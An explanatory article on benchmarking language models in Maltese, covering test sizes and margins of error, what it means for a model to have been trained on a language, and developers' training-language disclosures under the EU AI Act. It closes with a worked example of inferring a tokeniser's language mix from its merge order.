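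Belebele's margin of error is also a little too narrow, because its questions aren't fully independent. Of its 488 passages, 412 have two questions, and a model that misreads a passage may get both wrong. In the extreme case, where both answers are always right or wrong together, the margin would be 4.5 points instead of 3.3.

Gemma 2 Instruct 9B scored 83.9% on Belebele, while mT0-XXL, the best of the models whose training languages are public, scored 81.7%. The difference is about 20 questions out of 900. With separate samples, a gap between scores this high would need to be about 3.5 points to be significant, so 2.2 points would not be enough. But both models answered the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. If $b$ is the number of questions that only Gemma got right and $c$ the number that only mT0-XXL got right, the test statistic is

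$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Here $b-c$ is about 20, so Gemma's lead is significant if $b+c$ is no more than about 104. The published percentages don't settle this, but MLRS, the server through which the University of Malta's language-technology group shares its work, offers a dataset of MELABench predictions. With both models' answers to each question, anyone could do the count.

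Taxi1500 is small, and its one-shot tests also cannot rank 35 of the models against each other. Those models all scored exactly 6.3, presumably because each gave every verse the same label. Adding more verses would not help unless the models began to tell the labels apart.

The size of the sentiment test is doubtful. Micallef and Borg list 595 sentences for training, 85 for validation and 433 for testing. The first two numbers fit a common 70/10/20 split, which would leave about 170 for testing. Borg also gives 433 for the old test of grammatical structure, so someone may have copied the figure into the wrong row of a table.

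The scores also suggest that the test has 171 sentences rather than 433. A model that always chooses the rarer sentiment label gets 26.0. With 171 sentences, correctly switching one sentence to the other label would raise the score to 27.0, and switching two would raise it to 28.0. With 433, the same changes would give 26.4 and 26.8. Across the zero-shot and one-shot results, 27.0 and 28.0 appear three times each. Other combinations of right and wrong answers could produce these scores on the larger test, but a test of 171 is the simpler explanation. If the test is that small, its margin of error is 7.5 points.

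Small tests can still detect large differences. BERTu, a model with 126 million weights that the Maltese group pretrained only on Maltese, scored 84.9 on SIB-200 after fine-tuning. The best model prompted without examples scored 60.9. This 24-point gap is well outside the margin of error for 204 items, so it is safe to conclude that a small specialised model can beat much larger general ones on this task. However, the test is too small to reliably rank two prompted models that score a few points apart.

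### Other ways to fill a gap

The method that takes the least work is to use the Maltese part of a multilingual dataset, as MELABench does with SIB-200 and Belebele. Labelling the SIB-200 sentences took each annotator only roughly 33 hours and produced tests in 205 languages, because professional translators had already translated the sentences for FLORES. But a language gets only the tasks that suited the original project, and any error in the shared labels appears in every language.

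Translating an English test offers a wider choice of tasks and is the most common method. In their 2026 audit of 51 benchmarks, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56% of the combinations of dataset and language were translations from English, 36% were native, and 8% were partly adapted. Machine translation costs little, but someone still has to check the results. When Thellmann and colleagues ran automated checks on EU20 in 2026, they found more mistranslations in some of its datasets than in others. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, was notably bad, while the science questions of ARC were comparatively clean. They released corrected versions, but they recommend using such checks to decide what people should review first, not to replace human review.

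Human translation, which the European Commission chose for EU MMLU in 2026, avoids many of those errors but costs more. Neither kind of translation removes the assumptions of the English original, so a question about American law still tests knowledge of American law even when the Maltese is perfect.

Native speakers can instead write the test themselves, or collect text from their own community and label it. This gives researchers control over the subjects and the style of language, but they have to repeat the work for every language. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the datasets best suited to local culture also tended to cover the fewest languages. One of their examples is Samiksha, a 2026 benchmark that builds on input from communities in India. The cost is hard to estimate from published work because only 17 of the 51 benchmarks report anything about annotators' pay. Eight report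 the annotators' background, such as where they came from or their level of education.

Some kinds of native data can take very little work to collect. Borg describes an interface that plays a Maltese sentence for visitors to type, with the backspace key disabled so that typing errors stay in. Each visitor adds a few natural spelling mistakes to a dataset for testing spell-checkers, so no expert has to invent them.

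School exams provide questions originally written in the language, with official answers. TUMLU, a 2025 benchmark for Turkic languages, uses middle-school and high-school questions, and INCLUDE is built in a similar way. Researchers don't have to write the questions, but they may need permission to republish them, and they have to convert them into a form that a program can mark. Exams also vary in difficulty between countries, so a score of 70% in Kazakh and one of 60% in Uzbek may reflect differences between the exams more than the model's ability in each language. Maltese schools examine mathematics and the sciences mainly in English, which leaves fewer subjects to draw on.

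Proxy tests don't need reference answers in the target language. MUG-Eval, from 2025, gives two copies of a model a problem that they can solve only by exchanging information in that language. In a version of Twenty Questions, one copy knows a secret word and the other asks questions to find it. The score is how often they succeed, so nobody has to judge the prose. The method could be extended to Maltese quickly and would test generation, where reference-based scores are weakest.

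However, a proxy test measures only whether the message gets through. Two copies of the same model might understand each other in ungrammatical Maltese that a native speaker would find hard to follow, or they might drift into Italian or English. A language identification program can detect the drift but not the bad grammar. A proxy test is therefore better at identifying models that cannot communicate in Maltese than at showing that a model writes it well.

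### What Maltese has gained since

The main addition is *SentiMalti*, the social-media sentiment test from May 2026. Its new sentences and the earlier Maltese sentiment data total 3,772 sentences, only some of which are for testing. The team kept sentences that mix languages realistically. The new material is fairly balanced, with 39% positive, 31% negative and 30% neutral. The best results were 68.65 for Aya-101, prompted with five examples, and 68.36 for a fine-tuned BERTu.

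That difference of 0.29 points is too small to support a ranking. MLRS's *BERTu (Maltese Sentiment Analysis)*, the page for the released model, reports 69.07, which would put BERTu ahead. It also shows that each pass through the training data took 165 steps of 16 sentences. That is about 2,640 sentences, or 70% of the dataset, which leaves at most 1,132 for validation and testing combined. Even if all of those were test items, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points. The errors are more informative than the overall scores, because BERTu separated positive from negative better, while Aya-101 chose "neutral" too often.

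The new dataset is probably also a harder test. On the old two-label set, the fine-tuned mT5-Small scored 100, while BERTu scored 83.0. Micallef and Borg could not explain the perfect score but suggested that the task was too simple. A simple task doesn't explain BERTu's lower score, and people seldom agree completely about sentiment, so a fault in the data or in the mT5-Small training run seems at least as likely.

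Outside MELABench, *Maltese crowS-pairs dataset* (Borg and Borg, 2024) provides sentence pairs for nine types of bias. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other changes as little as possible to make it about an advantaged group. A tester can check to which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. This would test social bias, which none of MELABench's 11 tasks covers. Borg also listed a Maltese version of MultiWOZ, a test of dialogues in which a user books a hotel or a train, as under construction in June 2025.

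MLRS's public leaderboard, *A Maltese Evaluation Language Benchmark*, does not yet reflect these additions. It still has the original 11 tasks and no separate column for SentiMalti. Its maintainers invite other researchers to contribute datasets and results. Anyone who submits a model must also describe how it was trained, including the last training stage that included Maltese.

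## What it means for a model to have been trained on a language

Submitters to the MELABench leaderboard are asked for the last training stage that included Maltese, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing what text the model learned from. A model has exposure to a language if it was trained on text in that language. A solved example in a prompt doesn't count as exposure because it doesn't change the model's weights. A useful description of exposure also gives the training stage and the amount of text.

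### Support, ability and encoding

A developer's list of supported languages describes the product and can omit languages in the training data. *Focusing on Language* (2025) notes that Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, officially supports eight languages but was trained on more. Some developers publish only the list of supported languages.

Exposure to a language also differs from measured ability in it. Google pretrained its mT5 models on 101 languages, including Maltese. Another team made mT0 by tuning mT5 on instructions, with no Maltese among the listed tuning languages. The largest versions of the two models therefore have the same known exposure to Maltese. Yet in tests by Micallef and Borg, mT5 scored 29.3% on Belebele, where guessing gives 25%, and mT0 scored 81.7%. The tuning presumably taught the model how to answer questions, which let it use the Maltese it had learned in pretraining.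 Aya-23, a Cohere model with no Maltese on its published language list, scored 39.3%, ten points more than mT5.

A tokeniser's ability to encode a language does not prove that the model was trained on it. *mT5* (Xue, Constant et al., 2020) describes a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens with a byte fallback, which breaks any character missing from the vocabulary into bytes. The tokeniser can therefore encode any string, including text in languages that never appeared in training.

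### Amount and quality

A list of training languages gives each language one entry, however much text there was. mT5's corpus came from 71 monthly crawls of the web and had about 1,300 times as many English pages as Maltese ones. To keep small languages from almost disappearing, Xue and colleagues drew training text from language $L$ with probability

$$p(L) \propto |L|^{\alpha},$$

where $|L|$ is the amount of text in the language and $\alpha$ is a number they chose. With $\alpha = 1$, each language would have its natural share, and with $\alpha = 0$ all would have the same share. They used 0.3, which reduced English's lead over Maltese from 1,300 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

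| Language | Tokens in corpus (billions) | Share of training | Approximate passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,733 | 5.67% | 0.02 |
| Italian | 162 | 2.43% | 0.15 |
| Arabic | 57 | 1.66% | 0.3 |
| Maltese | 5.2 | 0.64% | 1.2 |
| Yoruba | 0.05 | 0.20% | 40 |

The last column follows from mT5's training length of about a trillion tokens. Training used only a fiftieth of the available English text but went through the Maltese text slightly more than once and the Yoruba text about 40 times. Repeating 50 million tokens 40 times is much less useful than training on 2 billion different ones, so a language's share of training can overstate the model's exposure to it.

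Xue and colleagues also tested the effect of the amount of training data directly by training another version of one mT5 model with $\alpha = 0.7$, which gives low-resource languages a smaller share. They then tested it on XNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 70.6% in Swahili and rose from 81.5% to 82.8% in Russian.

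Quality mattered at least as much in these experiments. The original corpus kept only pages with at least three lines of 200 or more characters, which removed many menus and fragments. Without that filter there were more Swahili pages, but accuracy in Swahili dropped to 69.4%.

The figure of 5.2 billion Maltese tokens should therefore be treated with caution. It is 11 times the size of the main Maltese corpus, although the two counts may define a token differently. The tokens come from web pages that a program labelled as Maltese with at least 70% confidence, so some of the text is probably not Maltese. The average Maltese page has about 2,300 tokens, compared with 900 for an English page, partly because tokenisers split Maltese words into more pieces. Long EU documents may explain part of the remaining difference, but we can't tell from the token count alone how much of the text is good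 Maltese.

### The language of the instructions

Instruction-tuning data can include text in a language without including any instructions in that language. For example, it might pair a Maltese news story with the English request "Write a headline for this article".

In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the instructions' language separately from that of the texts. They took BLOOM, an open model pretrained on 46 languages, and tuned it on two versions of a dataset with the same texts in those 46 languages. In one version all the instructions were in English, while in the other many were machine-translated into the language of the text. The translated instructions raised the model's XNLI accuracy by about four points when the test instructions were human translations into other languages, but lowered it by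 about four points when the test instructions were in English. Since the texts were the same, the instructions caused these changes, so a record of exposure should list the languages of the instructions separately from those of the texts.

### How MELABench classifies its models

Micallef and Borg classified each model by whether it was instruction-tuned and by the last training stage that included Maltese, according to its published documentation. Their paper reports 55 models, but counting each model size in its summary table gives 53.

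| Last stage with Maltese | Models with pretraining only | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| None listed | 13 | 8 |
| Pretraining | 10 | 8 |
| Instruction tuning | – | 3 |
| Not known | 5 | 6 |

The three models tuned on Maltese, Aya-101 and two sizes of EuroLLM Instruct, were all built on models already pretrained on it. The row therefore covers models trained on Maltese at both stages, and the results can't show what tuning on Maltese would do for a model with no earlier exposure to it.

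The codes also don't record how much Maltese a model was trained on. MaLA-500, which covers 511 languages, has the same code as mT5, though the amounts may differ. Micallef and Borg acknowledge that the number of Maltese tokens and their share of the training data would greatly affect results. They also say that models have probably been trained on languages missing from the published lists. Their code "None" therefore means that no list includes Maltese, and a model with that code may still have been trained on some.

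### Why "120 languages" can mislead

When a model's two training stages cover different languages, Micallef and Borg count every language that appears in at least one stage. They mark these counts with an asterisk, but a reader who sees only "mT0, 120 languages" may assume that both stages covered all 120.

The original papers confirm the two parts of the total. Xue and colleagues report 101 pretraining languages, and Muennighoff and colleagues report 46 tuning languages. If $P$ is the pretraining set and $T$ the tuning set, then

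$$|P \cap T| = |P| + |T| - |P \cup T| = 101 + 46 - 120 = 27.$$

Only about 27 languages were in both pretraining and tuning, while 74 were in pretraining alone and 19 were in tuning alone. These numbers are approximate because they depend on how each team counts varieties of a language. The program that sorted mT5's corpus distinguished 107 "languages", but Xue and colleagues reported 101 because they did not count six that were romanised versions of others, such as Russian in Latin letters.

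Maltese is among the 74. It is on mT5's list but is not one of the 46 tuning languages, which are the same ones BLOOM was pretrained on. Twi, a language of Ghana, is by contrast not on mT5's list, and it appears in the tuning data only in translation exercises. Muennighoff and colleagues did not test mT0 in any human language that appeared only in its tuning data, so its count of 120 includes languages for which they offered no evidence of ability.

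| Model | Listed languages | In pretraining | In tuning | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Aya-101 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| mT0 | 120 | 101 | 46 | About 27 |

BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, has little more than a third of mT0's total number of languages, but more languages that appear in both pretraining and instruction tuning. Aya-101's tuning data covers 101 languages, according to *Aya Model* (2024), and Micallef and Borg's table treats them as the same 101 that were in its pretraining. mT0 therefore has the longest language list of the three models but the fewest languages in both stages. Reporting separate counts for each stage would avoid this problem, and developers who have the combined list already have those counts.

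### Incidental exposure

Text in an unlisted language can enter a corpus by accident. The main study of this, *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022), examined six corpora used to train supposedly English-only models. The researchers ran a language identification program on each line and counted the line as non-English if the program labelled it so with more than 60% confidence. For the largest corpus, C4, they checked only the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the total.

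Every corpus contained non-English text, ranging from about 300,000 to 406 million tokens. This was less than 1% of the text even in web corpora. C4 contained non-English text even though its makers kept only pages that a classifier rated at least 99% likely to be English.

The counts are estimates, and some are more accurate than others. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 lines from each corpus that the program had labeled non-English. In a collection of stories, 77 of the 200 were plain English or not language at all, often because the program had misclassified short lines of dialogue. In C4, only four were errors. The large totals come mainly from web text, where the program was more accurate.

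They then tested models trained on these corpora in about 50 languages. For RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, they compared the amount of training text in each language with the model's accuracy at labelling parts of speech. The rank correlation was between 0.51 and 0.67, depending on the model's size and whether it had extra training on the task. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor of accuracy.

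The correlation was much weaker for two other English models, BERT and T5. Their tokenisers replace anything outside their vocabulary with a placeholder, which happens often for some languages in non-Latin scripts. The corpus may contain text in such a language, but the model receives mostly identical placeholders and learns very little from it. Once Blevins and Zettlemoyer controlled for script, T5's correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.31.

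A correlation doesn't prove that the stray text produced the ability, because languages with more stray text may also share more names, loanwords and spelling with English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest retraining the models on text verified to be English, but consider it nearly impossible to remove every other language at that scale. Xue and colleagues' sampling experiment is better evidence that the amount of text has an effect, because they varied the amount directly, though only for languages they had included on purpose.

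Multilingual models are also trained incidentally on text in languages they were not intended to cover. Thai is not one of BLOOM's 46 languages, but Muennighoff and colleagues found it in 0.006% of the pretraining text they checked, which implies about 20 million tokens overall. After tuning, BLOOM improved on XNLI in every language tested, including Thai. The model might have exploited differences in wording between the paired sentences, but the researchers concluded that these were probably too small to explain the result.

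All these corpora are small by current standards. Recent models commonly train on ten trillion tokens or more. At a stray share of 0.006%, ten trillion tokens would include 600 million stray tokens, more than the 467 million in the main Maltese corpus. Better filtering may have reduced that share since 2022, but a language's absence from the list of training languages is still weak evidence that a large recent model has seen none of it.

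### Hard cases

If a developer trains a model on Arabic and Italian but not Maltese, the model has no exposure to Maltese, however well it does on a Maltese test, because exposure depends only on the training data. Any ability it has in Maltese comes from cross-lingual transfer. Italian would help with Maltese words such as *karozza* and *fenomenali*. Arabic would help less than its family relationship to Maltese suggests, because the model would have learned the root of *kiteb* in a different script.

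Aya-23 is close to a real example, since its 23 languages include both Arabic and Italian. Its 39.3% on Belebele shows some understanding of written Maltese. When translating FLORES sentences into Maltese, it scored 0.5 out of 100 without an example and 11.6 with one, while EuroLLM Instruct 9B scored 68.7 with one. We would expect this pattern from transfer, which helps a model recognise words more than produce them. But incidental exposure could also have contributed, and the scores don't distinguish the two.

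A model whose only Maltese training data was translation pairs has had narrow exposure to the language, and what it learned depends on the direction of translation. In the tuning that produced BLOOMZ and mT0, the training loss counted only the answer, not the input. A model tuned this way to translate Maltese into English is trained to interpret Maltese but not to write it. Translating into Maltese trains it to write the language, but only when an English text supplies the content. Neither direction teaches the model to summarise a Maltese article or answer a Maltese question. An accurate description of such exposure would be "instruction tuning, translation only, English to Maltese" rather than "trained on Maltese".

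A model may also have been tuned on Maltese answers to English instructions, as Aya-101 and EuroLLM Instruct were, according to Micallef and Borg. They repeated their tests with instructions that had been machine-translated into Maltese and corrected by a native speaker. Results were mixed but generally worse, and the models tuned on Maltese had some of the largest drops in performance when they were given no examples. A Maltese speaker might therefore have to write to these models in English to get the best Maltese from them.

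Their description may be too strong for Aya-101. *Aya Dataset* (2024), which presents the Aya project's training collection, reports that the team translated several datasets into 101 languages as pairs of prompts and completions. If Aya-101 was tuned on the Maltese pairs, and both the prompts and the completions were translated, the model did see some instructions in Maltese. But translated instructions may differ from what a Maltese speaker would type.

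The last case is a model that answers in the wrong language. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models in March 2026 on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Each answer could earn up to two points each for accuracy, fluency and completeness, but got zero for fluency if it was in the wrong language. Cohere's Aya Expanse, the only model in the study classed as multilingual, scored 82.3% in English, 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. It often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language. Five models classed as mainly English, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, averaged 88.2% in Kazakh and 87.3% in Mongolian.

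Answering in the wrong language doesn't fully explain the Kazakh score. A correct and complete answer in Kyrgyz would still have earned four of the six points, or 67%, so most of the answers must also have been poor in content. With only 50 questions and one researcher, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of more than 70 points is far too large to be due to chance.

Beibitkhan concludes that Aya Expanse did worst in languages its developer claims it supports, but this seems to be a mistake about which languages the model was trained on. The study says the model was trained on more than 100 languages, but the paper it cites for this is about a different model, Aya-101. Cohere lists 23 languages for Aya Expanse, and neither Kazakh nor Mongolian is among them, so the result is better read as a failure in two languages that Cohere never said the model could handle.

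Kyrgyz is not on the list either, so the Kyrgyz words probably came from incidental exposure. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) gives another sign that the list is incomplete. It measures whether a model's output is in the requested language. With one baseline method, the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse scored 93.5 for Maltese and 69.1 for Kazakh. With a second baseline, it scored 11.9 and 46.1. Maltese is not on the model's list, yet the model can evidently produce text recognisable as Maltese, though not reliably. The scores are weak evidence of whether that Maltese is correct.

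A model can answer in the wrong language even when it was trained on the right one. Xue and colleagues found that mT5 sometimes switched to English after they fine-tuned it only on English questions, although its pretraining had included the test languages. It answered "six years" where the Spanish text had *seis años*, and once began a Russian word in Latin letters and finished it in Cyrillic. When they mixed one part multilingual pretraining text with every hundred parts fine-tuning data, invalid answers from the two smallest models fell by more than 70%.

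## When the developer does not say which languages were used

Researchers can describe mT5's exposure to Maltese in detail because Google published the model's language list, page counts and sampling rule. Developers publish nothing comparable for the models that most people now use. To find out whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 was trained on Maltese text, researchers have only a few general sentences from the developer and what they can infer from the tokeniser and test scores.

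### How often developers disclose languages

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay and colleagues audited benchmarks and also checked what developers had reported about 23 models released between 2024 and 2026, 15 with public weights and eight closed. They read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for each release and gave a point for each of five things reported: the languages of the training data, at least one multilingual evaluation dataset, the languages in that evaluation, a named method for detecting test contamination, and the results of using that method.

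| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Training languages disclosed | 60% | 0% |
| Evaluation languages listed | 73% | 12% |
| Contamination results reported | 20% | 0% |
| Mean score out of 5 | 2.47 | 0.75 |

The sample is small, but if disclosure were unrelated to whether the weights were public, a gap as wide as nine of 15 against none of eight would occur less than 1% of the time.

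Six of the 15 open-weight models were also released without naming their training languages. Even when a developer does name them, there may be little evidence of how well the model handles each one. The developer of Sarvam, an Indian model, trained it on 22 Indian languages, but the published evaluation centres on one new dataset, and another language model marks the answers.

Uppadhyay and colleagues propose a standard "multilingual evaluation card" on which developers would have to disclose datasets for each language and account for contamination. They describe the card in only one sentence, and it isn't clear whether they mean test datasets, training datasets or both. If the card covered only test datasets, a developer could complete it and still leave the model's exposure to each language unknown. A useful entry for Maltese, for example, would also give the training stage, the kind of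 text and a rough amount, such as "pretraining, web pages, 1 to 5 billion tokens; instruction tuning, translation only".

### The EU's training-content summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model's weights are public. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has a field for languages.

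One field on the form is for the "linguistic characteristics of the overall training data". Developers are to describe the languages there "where applicable", with a focus on the official languages of the EU. The Commission reasons that companies building products on a model can then judge how diverse its data is and make up for gaps. However, the form sets no minimum level of detail, so a developer can fill the field with a sentence that doesn't list the languages.

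Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of their data. For text, they tick one of three boxes on a form: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The main Maltese corpus has 467 million tokens, which is less than 0.005% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. A developer could include all of it or none without visibly changing the form.

The summary must cover every stage of training, but its linguistic field describes all the data together, so a reader can't tell which stage included a given language. mT0's count of 120 languages has the same problem.

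In another field, developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A Maltese newspaper on such a list would be better evidence of exposure to Maltese than a phrase about EU languages. But no provider had named the websites it crawled, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. The Commission's drafting may have contributed to this. The form calls for names such as "example.com", but the notice describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form", and several developers gave only categories of website.

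Developers have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market before the obligation began. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office spent the previous year helping developers comply and holding technical discussions with them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

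Few developers published a summary during that year. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future, a group that campaigns for public access to digital resources, found only very brief descriptions of training data in the documentation for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively up to 12 January 2026 and found only five summaries, none from a major developer. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August. Its running index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but don't have one.

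### What five companies wrote about languages

OpenAI uses the same sentence as the entire entry on languages in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). According to that sentence, the data is multilingual and strong in English, with "substantial representation across EU official languages" and languages from elsewhere in the world.

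The newest data for these models dates from August 2025, February 2026 and August 2026 respectively. Other entries did change. For example, OpenAI ticked a higher range of video hours for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.2. The sentence is general enough to fit three very different mixes of languages, though the mix may have stayed the same.

SpacexAI (formerly xAI) uses the same sentence, word for word, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The two companies are unlikely to have written it independently, and because it fits both companies' data, it doesn't help someone choose between their models for work in Maltese.

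Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and seven named models based on it. Google writes that its models "are trained to work with a breadth of languages", which include the official EU languages and are "representative of the internet in general". "Trained to work with" describes the purpose of the training more than the data, but the comparison with the internet, taken literally, allows a rough estimate. Maltese is about 0.03% of Common Crawl, so ten trillion tokens in the same proportions would include about 3 billion in Maltese, some of them mislabelled. But developers filter web text and change the balance between languages, so the real figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

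Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is the most specific of the group. Anthropic writes that it deliberately included a range of languages, such as English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Basque, Breton and Korean. A Breton speaker can learn from this that the model trained on some Breton, but not how much. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), for the small open model Ministral 3 3B, refers only to "broad representation of official EU languages".

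| Developer | Models | Languages named | Official EU languages | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | English | "Substantial representation" | Weakly implied |
| SpacexAI | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | English | "Substantial representation" | Weakly implied |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro family | None | Included | Implied |
| Mistral AI | Ministral 3 3B | None | "Broad representation" | Weakly implied |
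| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Seven | Not mentioned as a group | Not mentioned |

None of the five mentions Maltese. Google's wording implies that its data includes some Maltese, since it is an official EU language. "Substantial representation" across the official languages is weaker evidence, because it could be true if 23 of them had plenty of text and Maltese had almost none. Anthropic lists its seven languages only as examples, so the absence of Maltese isn't evidence that the model had no exposure to it.

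We also can't tell what kind of Maltese text these models might have learned from. OpenAI and SpacexAI both write that they use other models to generate synthetic data for areas where training data is scarce, including some languages. Neither company names the languages, though Maltese is an obvious candidate. A model that learned mostly from machine-written Maltese might pick up the mistakes of the model that wrote it.

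The dataset fields can be more informative than the language field, because a reader can look up which languages a named dataset contains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI all name Common Crawl, which contains Maltese, so their models probably trained on at least a little Maltese unless filters removed it. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), which covers a speech model, gives even clearer evidence. It repeats the stock sentence about languages but also lists FLEURS, a dataset of recorded speech in 102 languages, including Maltese. The use of FLEURS also raises the possibility of test contamination, because FLEURS uses the FLORES sentences behind three of MELABench's tasks.

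### How the Lab grades the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab gives each summary two grades, using the method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed, which has 242 checks across eight sections. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade covers how easily people can find and understand the information.

In *GPT-5.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab graded a June version of OpenAI's summary 67.59% (C+) for transparency and 47.52% (D+) for usefulness. The reviewers objected that OpenAI had not listed the exact training languages or mentioned all the EU languages. They rated the clarity problems in that section, which also included vague contact details, as high-severity.

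The overall transparency grades are a poor guide to which company discloses most about languages. Claude Opus 5 got a C and GPT-5.5 a C+, although Anthropic named seven languages and OpenAI named only English. Anthropic scored slightly higher in the section that includes the linguistic field, with 71.09% for transparency in the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), compared with 67.39% for GPT-5.5. But most of that section's 54 checks have nothing to do with languages.

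Some developers have completed the form much better. The AI Accountability Lab gives the summary for the Swiss open model Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and the summaries for two models from the French company Pleias an A+ for both. The Lab also cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating whether developers' summaries comply with the law.

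### Why developers keep this information private

The balance between languages affects how well a model works, as the experiment with mT5's sampling rule showed. Finding a good balance takes many expensive training runs, and a rival could copy a published one for free, which gives developers a reason not to disclose theirs. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral AI as writing, "We do not communicate on our training datasets", and as including those datasets among its proprietary assets.

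Disclosure can also create legal and security risks. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train Claude, and a detailed list of sources could give other rights holders grounds to sue. Licences may require a developer to keep a supplier's data confidential. A public list of crawled sites would help anyone trying to plant misleading text in a model's training data.

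Even developers who want to disclose the training languages can also find it hard to list them accurately. They identify languages with programs that make mistakes, especially in small languages, and large web corpora contain text that nobody meant to include. A precise list could therefore omit languages that are in the data and include others that are not.

The European Commission accepted part of this case. In its *General FAQ*, it explains that the required level of detail varies by source to protect trade secrets. Open Future (2024) had argued while the rules were being developed that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket excuse when there are legitimate reasons to publish.

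These reasons apply much more strongly to exact shares and individual sources than to a list of languages with broad size ranges. A rival would learn little from knowing that a model was trained on between 1 and 10 billion tokens of Maltese. Small languages are a partial exception because few organisations publish in them. A developer that reported a large amount of Maltese news would in effect identify the handful of newspapers it came from, but it could still name the language without giving the amount.

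### Inferring languages from a tokeniser

A published tokeniser contains information about the text its developer built it from. Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pairs in that text first, and the tokeniser stores the merges in order. If an early merge joins a pair of letters that is common in Maltese but rare in English, the text must have contained a lot of Maltese or of another language in which that pair is common.

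Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference Attack*, turned this idea into a method for estimating each language's share of the sample:

1. Choose the possible languages and collect some text in each.
2. Take the tokeniser's merges in order. Before merge number $t$, apply all the earlier merges to each language's text and count the adjacent pairs. Let $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ be how often pair $p$ then occurs in language $i$, relative to the amount of text.
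3. Let $\alpha_i$ be the unknown share of language $i$, and $m_t$ the pair that the tokeniser merged at this step. That pair must have been at least as common in the whole mixture as every other pair $p$:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m_t}^{(t)} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)}.$$

4. Find the shares that fit these inequalities, given that no share is negative and that they add up to 1.

The collected text never matches the original sample exactly, so there may be no set of shares that satisfies every inequality. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and look for the shares that minimise the total violation. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, because the unknown quantities are only added together or multiplied by known numbers.

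Suppose a tokeniser's sample contained only English and Maltese, with $m$ as the Maltese share. The counts below, per 1,000 pairs, are invented.

| Pair | In English | In Maltese | In the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 0 | $30 - 30m$ |
| i + l | 5 | 25 | $5 + 20m$ |
| i + n | 20 | 5 | $20 - 15m$ |
| t + a | 6 | 22 | $6 + 16m$ |

The tokeniser's first merge is *th*, which must have been at least as common as *il*. That gives $30 - 30m \ge 5 + 20m$, so the Maltese share $m$ was at most 50%. The second merge is *il*, which must have been at least as common as *in*. That gives $5 + 20m \ge 20 - 15m$, so the share was at least 43%. The third merge is *in*, ahead of *ta*, which lowers the upper limit to about 45%. Three merges have narrowed the share to between 43% and about 45%, and real tokenisers often have 100,000 merges or more.

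Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenisers they had trained on known mixtures, and it recovered the shares accurately. They then estimated that 39% of the data used to train the tokeniser of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, was in languages other than English. The estimate was useful evidence about a closed model, but it concerns only that tokeniser and can't be carried over to GPT-6 Astra.

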